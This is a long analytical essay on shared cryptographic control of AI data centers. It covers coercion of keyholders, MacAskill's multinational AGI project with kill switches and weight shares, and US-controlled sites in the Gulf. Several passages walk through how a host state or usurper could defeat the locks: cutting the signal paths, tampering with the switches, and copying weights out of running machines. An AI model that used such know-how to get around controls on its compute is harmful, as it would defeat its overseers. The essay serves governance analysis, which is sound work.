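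The April ceremony revealed a weakness that distance does not fix. For one day, the staff of a single organization in California filled in for officers who would normally have attended in person. Everyone involved had a good reason, and the internet needed the signatures. A host state could create a similar reason by closing its airports or cutting communications, then ask the keyholders to delegate their authority to someone local. A scheme's emergency rules should require as many independent approvals as its ordinary rules, even if a cluster sometimes stands idle as a result.

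### Attacks on cryptocurrency owners

The nearest measured evidence on how often people give up a key under physical threat comes from robberies of cryptocurrency owners, since neither the Moscow case nor the root key shows this. Anyone who has the private key to cryptocurrency can transfer it irreversibly. Security researchers call these robberies wrench attacks, because an attacker with a cheap wrench can force someone to give up a key even if the encryption is unbreakable.

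*Investigating Wrench Attacks*, a peer-reviewed 2024 study by Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, drew on 10 interviews with victims and experts, 146 news articles and posts from online forums. It found that attackers ranged from organized criminals to victims' friends and relatives, and crimes from blackmail to murder. Victims included people with expertise in digital security. Many victims stayed silent because they feared another attack. Of 11 incidents that came up in the interviews, victims had reported only two to the authorities, according to Destination Certification's *Cryptocurrency wrench attacks*.

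The same article describes a man who endured weeks of abuse before he told his captors that he would hand over his keys. He escaped when they went to fetch his laptop. If a keyholder held out that long, a license that had to be renewed every several days would expire before he gave in, but nobody should plan on every keyholder being so brave.

These studies cannot show how likely a keyholder is to yield. News reports favor dramatic crimes and omit attacks that victims hide, so the number of people who refused and kept their money is unknown. State coercion also differs from robbery in ways that could make yielding more or less likely. Criminals have to work quickly and avoid the police, whereas a state can hold someone for months and call it an investigation. But a robber usually needs one person who controls the whole fortune, while a state facing a 5-of-9 rule needs five people. A cryptocurrency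 owner also gives up only their own money to save their life. A keyholder might resist longer because the harm would fall on a whole country, or give in sooner because one signature among five seems to matter little.

The finding about silence probably carries over best. A keyholder whom officials have threatened once has good reason to fear a second visit, even without a secrecy order, so the other keyholders should not assume they will hear about the threat.

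### Defenses and what they cost

*Anonymity* is the most obvious protection, since officials cannot threaten keyholders they cannot find. But somebody has to choose, pay and replace the keyholders, and that person becomes the first target. A capable intelligence service may also find the keyholders by tracing their communications. Secrecy also makes it impossible for the public to check that the keyholders are independent. If a government replaced five of nine secret keyholders with its own people, nobody outside would notice. ICANN instead published its officers' names and invited outsiders to watch, because the root key is useful only if people around the world trust it.

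A compromise would be to publish a pool of 60 qualified people and secretly give nine of them active keys. If officials picked people at random and everyone they threatened gave in, they would have to threaten about 30 people on average to reach five active keyholders (5 × 61/10 = 30.5). This would be much harder to do quietly than threatening five known people. The scheme would also endanger 51 people who hold no key and might be unable to prove it.

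Institutions have lawyers and money, can replace an employee who gives in, and can keep the people who operate the key out of the host state. Google had all these advantages in 2021 and still gave in when Russia threatened its staff in Moscow. An institution protects a key best if the host state cannot detain any of its staff or their close relatives. That rules out most large technology companies and much of the relevant expertise.

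Replacing keyholders regularly gives officials less time to find and pressure each one. The root key's officers rotate slowly. IANA records the replacement of three officers between October 2024 and February 2025, but two recovery shareholders have served since 2010. Every replacement requires vetting a new person and gives the government another chance to place someone loyal. The chips must also stop accepting the old keys, or officials can threaten former keyholders.

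With a *duress signal*, a keyholder appears to cooperate while secretly raising an alarm, for example by entering a special PIN. If the PIN produces an invalid signature, the cluster will not run and the captors will soon know why. A valid signature with a hidden alarm is safer for the keyholder, but it helps only if there is a delay before the job starts. The captors may also know that such PINs exist and demand both the normal PIN and the special one.

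An alarm does not ensure that anyone resists. Google gave in because it knew its executive was in danger. The alarm should therefore automatically trigger a response, such as suspending the keyholder's key for a month, instead of leaving the decision to worried colleagues. The drawback is that a hostile state could shut down a cluster abroad by threatening enough of its keyholders to set off the alarms.

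Keyholders who cannot act alone have the best answer to an ultimatum, if officials believe them. Apple told the committee that it could not remove the app, but the app was gone the next day. A keyholder's claim that it cannot act alone would need to be true and easy to check before any crisis, perhaps through public inspection of limits built into its signing device, such as a delay or a second approver abroad.

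Officials could still threaten one employee to obtain the approval of a colleague abroad. The colleague would have to refuse while someone they know sits in jail, much as some governments refuse to pay ransoms. A waiting period that nobody can shorten would make a 24-hour ultimatum useless, but officials could keep the employee in jail until the period ended. The most reliable protection is probably to have no one in the host state whose freedom a keyholder would trade for a signature, though the keyholders would then know less about the cluster they are supposed to oversee.

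## Keys held by foreign governments: the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

A foreign government is harder to intimidate than a company or a volunteer, because the host state cannot search that government's offices or jail its prime minister. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, proposes giving keys to several governments. A group of democracies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global system of communications satellites.

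The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The data centers would have kill switches (stop keys) that the leaders of all nine countries could use. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founder a weight share, so that two thirds of the founders, or six of nine, would have to agree to decrypt a model.

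Both safeguards are meant to protect against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centers once AGI existed. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he calls its details "almost certainly off-base". He also thinks the United States might refuse the kill switches. The draft treaty in his appendix does not mention them and has no clauses on weight shares, withdrawal or legal immunity.

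The voting rules would not stop a seizure, so the allies' protection depends on their keys. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

### Why Intelsat was safer to share

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States shared control of a technology it dominated. In 1964, the United States had about 60% of the votes in Intelsat, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from its partners. The first agreement committed the members to negotiate a permanent one, and the United States kept its promise to give up power. When the permanent agreement took effect in 1973, it capped the American share at 40%, and an American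 company began to hand over management of the system.

The United States had less reason to break that promise than it might have with AGI. An international satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and Intelsat's members had the right to own theirs. If the United States had seized the satellites, it would still have needed the cooperation of any country it wanted to reach, whereas a data center in Texas can run a model without any foreign partner.

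MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. That is true of making chips, but chips keep working after delivery, so the allies' bargaining position could weaken just as the project succeeds. The draft AGI treaty would be provisional, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then, the United States might have much less need to compromise.

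### A seizure, step by step

Suppose the project has built AGI, six founders have approved its use, and copies are running in Texas and Japan. A US president decides to seize the American half. He prepares in secret, because the allies can stop the machines as long as their signals get through. Troops enter every American data center at the same moment and cut its outside connections.

A stop signal could cross the Pacific in a fraction of a second, but the allied leaders would first have to find out what was happening and decide to send it. By then, it could no longer reach the chips. A backup satellite receiver would help only until a soldier unplugged it. If the president's engineers had secretly altered the switches beforehand, even a signal that arrived in time might do nothing.

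The weight shares do not protect copies that are already running, because the machines have decrypted the weights and the troops need only keep the power on. The president needs five more founders to open an encrypted model in storage, such as a newer version awaiting approval. He might manage without that model, since no lock prevents him from using the captured AGI and chips to train a successor.

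He could also use the stop keys against his allies. As the leader of a founding member, he has access to the switches in the data centers abroad. He could shut down those data centers just before sending in the troops, which would leave him in control of the only half still running. Requiring several leaders to act together would prevent this but would also slow the allies' response to a real seizure.

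The allies could still decrypt the stored models without the United States, because they hold eight of the nine weight shares and need only six. If they had kept copies of the encrypted files and could restart their own hardware, the president would face a rival project with the same AI and as much computing power as his own. This might worry him more than a kill switch he can disconnect.

### How the weight shares would work

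MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard way to split a key. Under a 6-of-9 rule, a computer treats the decryption key as a number, s, and chooses five random numbers, a₁ to a₅. These define a curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The nine founders receive the values f(1) to f(9), one each. Any six values determine the whole curve and therefore s. Five values are consistent with every possible s, so a group of five learns nothing about the key. (In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

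The mathematics is sound, but the computer that splits the key holds all of it, and so does any computer that later combines six shares. If either machine is in the United States, the host could keep a copy and use it without the founders. Methods that never assemble the key in one place would remove this weakness, but they would not protect a model during training, when the chips must have its weights in usable form. The project could keep its newest models safer by training them outside the United States, though American officials would probably object.

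### Locks that need continued approval

If the chips needed a new license every seven days, signed by six founders, they would stop within a week of a seizure unless the president obtained five foreign signatures. Cutting the connections would no longer help him, because it would also block the next license. A week with AGI might still be enough to copy the weights to unlocked hardware or find a flaw in the locks.

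*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers similar locks for a different purpose. Its draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI that could destroy humanity. If the parties feared that one of them would withdraw, they could install mutual kill switches, require all new AI chips to have locks that need several parties' continued approval, or move key infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it. The draft adopts none of these options, in favor of what MIRI calls minimal deterrence.

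The draft lists remote deactivation as one way its governing council might police chips. But the council would begin with only the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either country could block the deactivation of its own chips. If the chips instead needed both countries' approval to keep running, either country could stop them by withholding its approval.

Moving the hardware to a third country would make a seizure much harder to disguise as law enforcement. A president can send federal agents to Texas, but taking a data center in Switzerland would require an invasion or Swiss help. As the new host state, however, the third country could seize the hardware itself, which is also a concern for US-controlled data centers in the Gulf. A small country might also struggle to resist pressure from the power whose machines it was guarding.

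*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a mutual veto in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' compute through operating licenses. The blocs would rarely use it. Its main value would be as leverage for states that had fallen behind to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. A veto over only the riskiest training runs would do less damage but would probably be harder to build, according to the paper.

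### What binds a host in law

After a seizure, international law would probably favor the allies, but it would not give them physical access to the data center. A state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without permission, so Britain could not send police to guard a data center in Texas. The United Nations Charter also forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The MIRI draft is meant to loosen this rule by having its parties agree in advance not to treat measured sabotage or military strikes against forbidden AI projects as aggression.

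Permission keys have a small legal advantage over stop signals because of territorial sovereignty. A stop signal acts on machines inside the host state, so a host that had withdrawn its consent could call it a cyberattack. A government that declines to sign a license takes no action on foreign soil, although it might still break a promise to approve legitimate jobs.

A treaty would make the seizure illegal under international law as long as the host remained bound by it. The MIRI draft lets a party leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that time, it must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in past treaties. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite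 the sanctions it faced. MacAskill's draft has no exit clause. Under the usual rules, a state may leave a treaty without one only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and it must normally give a year's notice.

A president who planned a seizure would probably not wait a year, and American law might not require him to. Congress can override a treaty within the United States by passing a later statute. In 1979, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan without Congress's consent. A seizure could therefore violate international law but be valid under the law that American judges and soldiers follow.

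International organizations are often immune from this kind of interference. The UN's property, for example, is immune from "search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation" wherever it is. The project could seek the same protection in its own treaty, but the immunity might not cover data centers it rented from American companies. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 also protects certain organizations' property in the United States from search and confiscation, and it once covered Intelsat. But the president can withdraw this protection by executive order, and could do so shortly before sending in troops.

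The allies would also have trouble enforcing a judgment. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

### Retaliation behind the veto

If a host can ignore both the keys and the law, the foreign veto depends on what the other founders can do in response. International law allows an injured state to suspend some of its own obligations in proportion to the harm, but not to use force. The allies could prepare several such measures before any crisis.

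| Response | Who could make it | When the host would feel it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny access to compute abroad | Founders that host the other half | At once | The host keeps its own half and may disable theirs first |
| Stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment | Mainly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan | Over months or years | Chips already delivered keep working |
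| Close markets to the host's AI products | All the allies, especially the larger economies | Over weeks or months | A usurper may care little about exports |
| Sabotage or bomb the data centers | A few capable states | At once | It risks war with a nuclear power |

Chip supply looks like the allies' strongest lever. Scher and colleagues report that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of those chips. But MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan would have no key, and joining an embargo would be risky for it because it relies on American weapons for its defense.

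Assets held abroad can be useful in bargaining. In November 1979, Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran with their government's support, although embassies have some of the strongest protections in international law. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but Iran did not comply. The United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, and Iran freed the hostages in January 1981 under a deal that released much of the money. The frozen assets were not the only pressure on Iran, which was by then at war with Iraq. The bargaining took 14 months, which would be far too long if AGI could secure a usurper's power in weeks.

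*International Security Applications* models whether two rival blocs would keep to an AI agreement. In a simplified version, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The state that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the probability of catastrophe is c, breaking the agreement is worth (1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5, which is less than the value of keeping it once c exceeds about 11%. This is close to the paper's estimate that a 10% risk could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

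A usurper's payoffs could be very different from his country's. If absolute power is worth 3 to him and ordinary office is worth 1, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 56% to deter him. Trade sanctions may deter him even less, because the public bears most of the cost. Retaliation is more likely to work through other people, such as generals, investors and legislators, who stand to lose from the seizure and can still stop it. This probably won't work if AGI has already made the usurper independent of them.

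### Allies who give in together

The six-of-nine threshold is much harder for the president to reach if the allies decide independently than if some of them act together. If each of the eight allies has an independent 20% chance of giving in, he gets the five he needs only about 1% of the time. But Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have unusually close intelligence ties with the United States, and if those four gave in together, he would need only one more founder. If they act as a bloc with a 20% chance of giving in, and each of the other four still decides independently, his chance of success rises to about 12%, which is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴). These percentages are again only illustrative.

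An American president could put pressure on seven of the eight allied governments at once by threatening to withdraw from the alliances that guarantee their defense. New Zealand is the only ally in the group that currently has no such guarantee. An attack by another power would make the threat more persuasive. Because four refusals are enough to deny the president a quorum, each government might also hope that four others would refuse and bear his anger.

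The veto would be stronger if the founders did not depend on the host for defense. But MacAskill would encourage China to join as an ordinary member, without a key. He assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. The governments best able to resist American pressure are therefore likely to be those the United States trusts least.

### When a foreign keyholder abuses the veto

A foreign government could also threaten to stop the American data centers in order to win a trade dispute. MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use the kill switch alone. If each of the nine leaders had a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 9%. Requiring any three leaders to act together would reduce this to less than 0.01% if their decisions were independent. But this requirement would make a seizure easier, since the president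 could disable the safeguard by persuading six of the eight allies to do nothing.

Intelsat limited obstruction by lowering its voting threshold after a deadlock. If members had not agreed on certain important decisions after 60 days, the votes needed besides those of the United States fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply that, so the European members could not block a decision forever. A compute license could similarly require fewer signatures after a long deadlock, but a usurper could hold the data centers and wait for the requirement to drop. Relaxing the rule only for routine work would be safer.

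*International Security Applications* suggests allowing a baseline of computation that no government can switch off. The baseline could include small clusters, and models that the keyholders have permanently declared safe. This would reduce the harm from a spiteful veto, and a host might worry less about the locks if it knew that essential services would continue. The baseline would have to exclude AGI, or the usurper could keep running the model he had seized.

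A host would also worry about hidden flaws in the locks. The same paper warns that a bloc that designed the license mechanism could use one to restrict other countries' chips in unexpected ways. It recommends that rival states either review every design choice together or build separate security processors that check each other. The United States would presumably insist on one of these safeguards before allowing foreign locks in its largest data centers.

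### Why a host would accept

MacAskill argues that the project would give the United States money, foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips and a monopoly on AGI that it largely controls. Allies could also threaten, for example, to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own AGI project. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible because the United States would give up so little.

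This argument is weaker for the keys than for the rest of the plan. The voting rules let the United States control most decisions, but a reliable lock could stop half of the project's compute against its wishes. Releasing a model's weights would count as a major decision, which the United States could block with its 52% of the vote, yet any six of the eight allies could combine their key shares to decrypt the same weights without it. American negotiators would probably demand that every decryption require the US share.

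MacAskill offers a milder alternative to the kill switches, in which each founding country would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if others broke the agreement. He acknowledges that this would constrain the United States less. If an ally destroyed chips on its own soil, that would not weaken an American usurper, and a signal to destroy chips in Texas could fail in the same way as a signal to stop them.

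Timing may matter more than the exact design. MacAskill expects allies to demand more, and the United States to give up more, if their leaders believe AGI is near. The same belief would make exclusive control more tempting. A president who planned a seizure would refuse any lock that worked, but one who feared what a successor might do with AGI could have good reason to accept it. Members of Congress might support it for the same reason while they were unsure which party would be in power when AGI arrived.

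## US-controlled AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

American companies are helping to build very large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, mostly with American-designed chips. The US government uses export rules, contracts and American operators to try to keep control over how the host countries use them. The publicly known terms include no cryptographic lock, so these sites help show how much control a foreign party keeps without one.

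### Stargate UAE

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which the two countries announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts (GW). Running it would increase the UAE's current electricity use by about a quarter, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the company is unlikely to resist an order from the host state. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that G42 owns and funds the site. Chavez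 expected G42 to run the buildings and American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle to run the AI models and cloud services.

A preliminary agreement in 2025 reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 400,000 for American firms operating there and 100,000 for G42. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to CNA's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). G42 and its partners planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts (MW) by the end of 2026, but in late October it was unclear how much progress they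 had made.

### Humain's projects in Saudi Arabia

Humain, founded in 2025, also belongs to its host state. Since November 1, 2026, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has owned 51% of it and the state oil company Aramco 49% (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Humain runs more of its own hardware than G42 was expected to run at Stargate UAE. By September it had opened a cluster on AMD chips and a separate cloud service on Nvidia chips that government agencies were already using (TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*).

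In October Humain expanded its Nvidia order to as much as 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the first 14 MW, with about 6,000 chips, was due before the end of the year and the rest from mid-2027. An unnamed American client has reserved 50 MW. The deliveries depend on US export approvals, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain aims for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, so most of its announced capacity has not been built yet.

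| Project | Size and progress | Owner | Operator | Known security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW planned, first 200 MW due in 2026 | G42 | G42 for the buildings, American firms for the AI systems | Safeguards against passing technology to US adversaries, with no details published |
| Microsoft's cloud in G42 buildings, UAE | US approved chip exports in September 2024 | G42 owns the buildings | Microsoft | Contract with a joint compliance committee, financial penalties and arbitration in London |
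| Humain's own clusters | Nvidia and AMD clusters running, up to 84 MW of Nvidia capacity agreed | Humain | Humain | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" for the 35,000 chips |
| Amazon–Humain AI Zone, Saudi Arabia | Over $5 billion planned | Not disclosed | Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the cloud | Ordinary export controls, as of October 2025 |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | 100 MW under construction, first customer from late 2027 | DataVolt | DataVolt | Not disclosed |

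### What Washington asked for

American officials negotiated mainly over China. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, the agreements behind the November 2025 approvals include terms to keep sensitive technology from US adversaries, but the people who described them would not give specifics. Chavez expected the licenses to require activity logs and to give American officials the right to inspect. Inspections can reveal that someone has moved chips or rented them to a Chinese company, but they do little against a host that openly takes over the site, since it can refuse to let inspectors in.

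The United States also made export licenses for the UAE conditional on the country investing a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Because these investments are inside the United States, American officials could freeze them if the UAE breaks its promises.

In July 2026 the United States gave up some of its control over the UAE's supply of chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, moved the UAE into a more favored group of countries. Most buyers there still need a license for advanced AI chips. The exceptions are eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group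 D To Country Group A*. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 also have a temporary exemption, which expires on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

The exemption for government agencies matters most for multi-keyholder control. If the host's army can buy unlocked chips without a license, locks on a neighboring commercial cluster restrain the host much less. Washington could withdraw the exemption, but that would stop only future deliveries.

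### Control, layer by layer

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring a country's AI sovereignty partly by the share of its computing power that it controls independently. They compare importing AI hardware to buying foreign fighter jets, which leaves the buyer always dependent on the supplier. Their measure would be hard to apply to Stargate UAE, where different parties control the electricity, the chips and the models.

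The table uses Stargate UAE as its example and assumes that American firms run its AI systems, as Chavez expected. "The company" means those firms.

| Layer | Could Washington stop the site? | Could the company? | Could the host? | Who could keep it running after a break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | No | Yes, by closing it | The host |
| Power | No | It could switch off machines, but not the supply | Yes, within minutes | The host |
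| Building and cooling | Only slowly, by blocking spare parts | No, if G42 runs them | Yes, through G42 | The host, while its parts last |
| Chips | It could block new ones, but not seize those delivered | Yes, while it has access to them | Yes, by taking them | Whoever has them |
| Operating staff | Yes, by forbidding Americans to work there | Yes, by withdrawing them | Yes, by expelling them | The host, if it has trained replacements |
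| Software and updates | Yes, by ordering American suppliers to end service | Yes, by revoking logins and licenses | Yes, by cutting the connection | The host, with installed or open-source software |
| Model weights | Yes, by ordering the company to withdraw the model | Yes, by deleting them | Only by blocking access to them | The company elsewhere, and the host if it gets a decrypted copy |
| Export licenses | Not directly, because chips run without one | No | No | The host, but with fewer new chips and parts |

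The host country's simplest way to stop the site is to cut off its electricity. State-backed Emirati companies plan the UAE's power plants and grid together, and two of them are building a 1 GW gas plant to supply data centers. American officials cannot override the UAE's decision to supply or cut off the electricity.

The operator's strongest control is through software. Staff at a cloud company's headquarters can cancel logins and shut down the system that assigns jobs to machines. This works like a stop key, and the host can defeat it in the same way. The host could also replace the operator's software more easily than it could replace a lock built into the chip's circuits. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. Chips without one will run for anyone who can install working software on them.

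US legal power over data centers abroad is broad but mostly indirect. In November 2026, the US restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers outside China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. One Chinese company, Moonshot AI, canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. US rules can therefore drive away a data center's customers if they fear penalties. The rules would have less effect on a host government that had already decided to defy the US.

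### The host orders the operator out

Suppose the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is running an OpenAI model, and a dispute leads the UAE to expel the American staff and keep the hardware. What the UAE gains depends first on how much warning it gives.

If the staff had a day to leave, they could delete the model's weights, erase the disks and cancel every login. G42 would be left with working machines but no OpenAI model. A host government that wanted the model would do better to send police in without notice, move the staff away from their screens and cut the outside connections. The weights would then still be in the memory of running machines, and whether G42's engineers could copy them would depend on how well the operator had isolated them. Chavez reports that Microsoft considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design for its own site in the UAE, to separate the chips and weights from the building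 around them.

Losing the model might not matter much to the host. Emirati researchers have trained their own language models since 2023, and anyone can download models whose developers publish the weights. G42's engineers would have to reinstall the system software, reconnect the storage and learn to run a cluster that others had managed. That might take weeks for simple uses, such as answering questions with a downloaded model, and longer for a large training run. These estimates are guesses, because no host has tried this with a similar cluster.

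The machines would wear out slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the host could get no replacements, about 86% would still work after three years (0.95³). A cooling system that needed an unavailable part could cause trouble much sooner. The host's staff would also stop receiving security updates, although they could reduce the resulting risk by keeping the cluster off the internet.

The expulsion might not require the UAE to take many foreign chips. Humain's first 14 MW powers about 6,000 chips, or one per 2.3 kW. At that ratio, the 35,000 chips that G42 received permission to buy in 2025 would use about 80 MW. G42 could therefore own a large part of the first 200 MW, and it could have bought more chips since July under its exemption.

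The main deterrents to a UAE seizure are outside the data center. The United States could stop further chip shipments, freeze Emirati investments and withdraw military protection from a country that Iran attacked in 2026. The UAE would probably lose far more than it gained by seizing the 200 MW cluster. That could change if the cluster were running a system valuable enough to replace what Washington could take away, or if an Emirati leader cared more about personal power than about the country's losses. Other states have kept seized foreign property despite heavy retaliation.

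A periodic license that needed foreign signatures would change the outcome more than any existing control. Once the license expired, G42 could still repair and power its machines but could not use them.

Washington could also cause the break itself. An order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 could end OpenAI's service in Abu Dhabi in an afternoon, but the host would still have the buildings and chips. A host that expects such an order has good reason to train its own operators and store its own software in advance.

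### Legal reach over 775 data centers

American firms run data centers in many other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE or Humain.

A state can claim authority over its own citizens and companies abroad as well as over events on its territory. The study therefore assigned each project to the home country of its operator, meaning a company that ran the data center or provided its cloud services. It did not count companies that supplied only money or hardware. The researchers began with a list of well-known firms and their headquarters, then checked each project by hand.

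American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment. For projects described as involving AI, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. The Chinese share of all projects was 8% by number and 5% by value, though Richardson and colleagues think those figures are probably too low because public data is lacking.

The study then estimated how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim some authority over. It took another firm's estimate that 54% is in the United States, and added 48% of the remaining 46%:

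0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The result is rough, partly because projects worth 36% of the investment had no known operator. If American firms ran all of those too, the share abroad would be 84% and the total about 93%. The 54% comes from a survey of very large ("hyperscale") data centers, so the two parts of the sum do not measure quite the same thing. The sum also depends on the assumption that a dollar of investment buys the same computing power everywhere.

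The category of operator covers very different jobs, which is a larger problem for judging control. The study's list of well-known operators includes Microsoft, which can run the software on every machine in its cloud, and Equinix, which mainly rents customers space and power for their own machines. An American court could order either company to stop a particular AI model, but usually only Microsoft could do it. Stargate UAE would be hard to classify, because G42 runs the buildings and American firms would run the cloud.

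Richardson and colleagues say that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control. Several governments can claim authority over the same data center, and the result depends on their power to enforce the claim and on whether the company cooperates. The host state can send police to the data center, while the operator's home state can fine the company and prosecute its executives. If the two states openly broke with each other, the operator might obey its home government and still be unable to reach the machines.

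The same legal reach makes compute abroad a weaker hedge against an American usurper. If American cloud companies operated the foreign half of MacAskill's proposed project, a US president could order them to shut those sites down or reserve them for his own use. The allies' half would be more independent if local operators ran it, but in 2024 local operators accounted for only 11% of the investment covered by the study.

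### Data embassies

A *data embassy* is a data center, or part of one, where a state keeps its own data on foreign soil under an agreement that the host will not search or seize it. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, so that its government could keep working if an invasion or cyberattack destroyed its systems at home. Luxembourg promised that the premises would be inviolable, like a diplomatic mission, and that its officials would not enter without Estonia's permission.

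Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025. The draft has three arrangements:

- In a *private hub*, a foreign government would have a data center for its own exclusive use, with privileges and immunities set out in a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- In an *extended hub*, a company would run the data center and serve customers under the foreign state's law, again on the basis of a treaty.
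- In a *virtual hub*, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that state's court orders.

A private hub would come closest to protecting a foreign keyholder. A foreign government could keep a signing device or run its own cluster there, and Saudi police could not lawfully enter without that government's consent. A virtual hub would give much less protection, because the provider would still be a company in Saudi Arabia whose staff the police could detain.

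Saudi Arabia could withdraw any of these protections. The king can change or repeal an ordinary law by royal decree. A treaty is harder to abandon lawfully, but the foreign state would have no force on site to defend it. The host would still supply the power and the network, so it could stop a cluster without entering the room. These risks matter less for stored data, since Estonia can keep other copies of its records and encrypt the ones in Luxembourg. Immunity therefore suits backups better than a large cluster that has to keep running in place.

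### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes. On September 11, Amazon's website still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted, according to the Straits Times. Cloud companies usually spread a service over several data centers so that it survives the loss of one, but a military campaign can hit several at once.

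In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of where they said it was. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centers and AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed.

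Iran was not a party to any of the Gulf agreements, and it did not need a key to take Amazon's machines out of service. A group of states that puts compute abroad as insurance against seizure at home therefore also risks losing it to a third country's missiles. Such an attack could even benefit a usurper in the United States, because it might destroy the only computing power outside his control. However, an attacker who wants to use the locked hardware still has to capture it intact.

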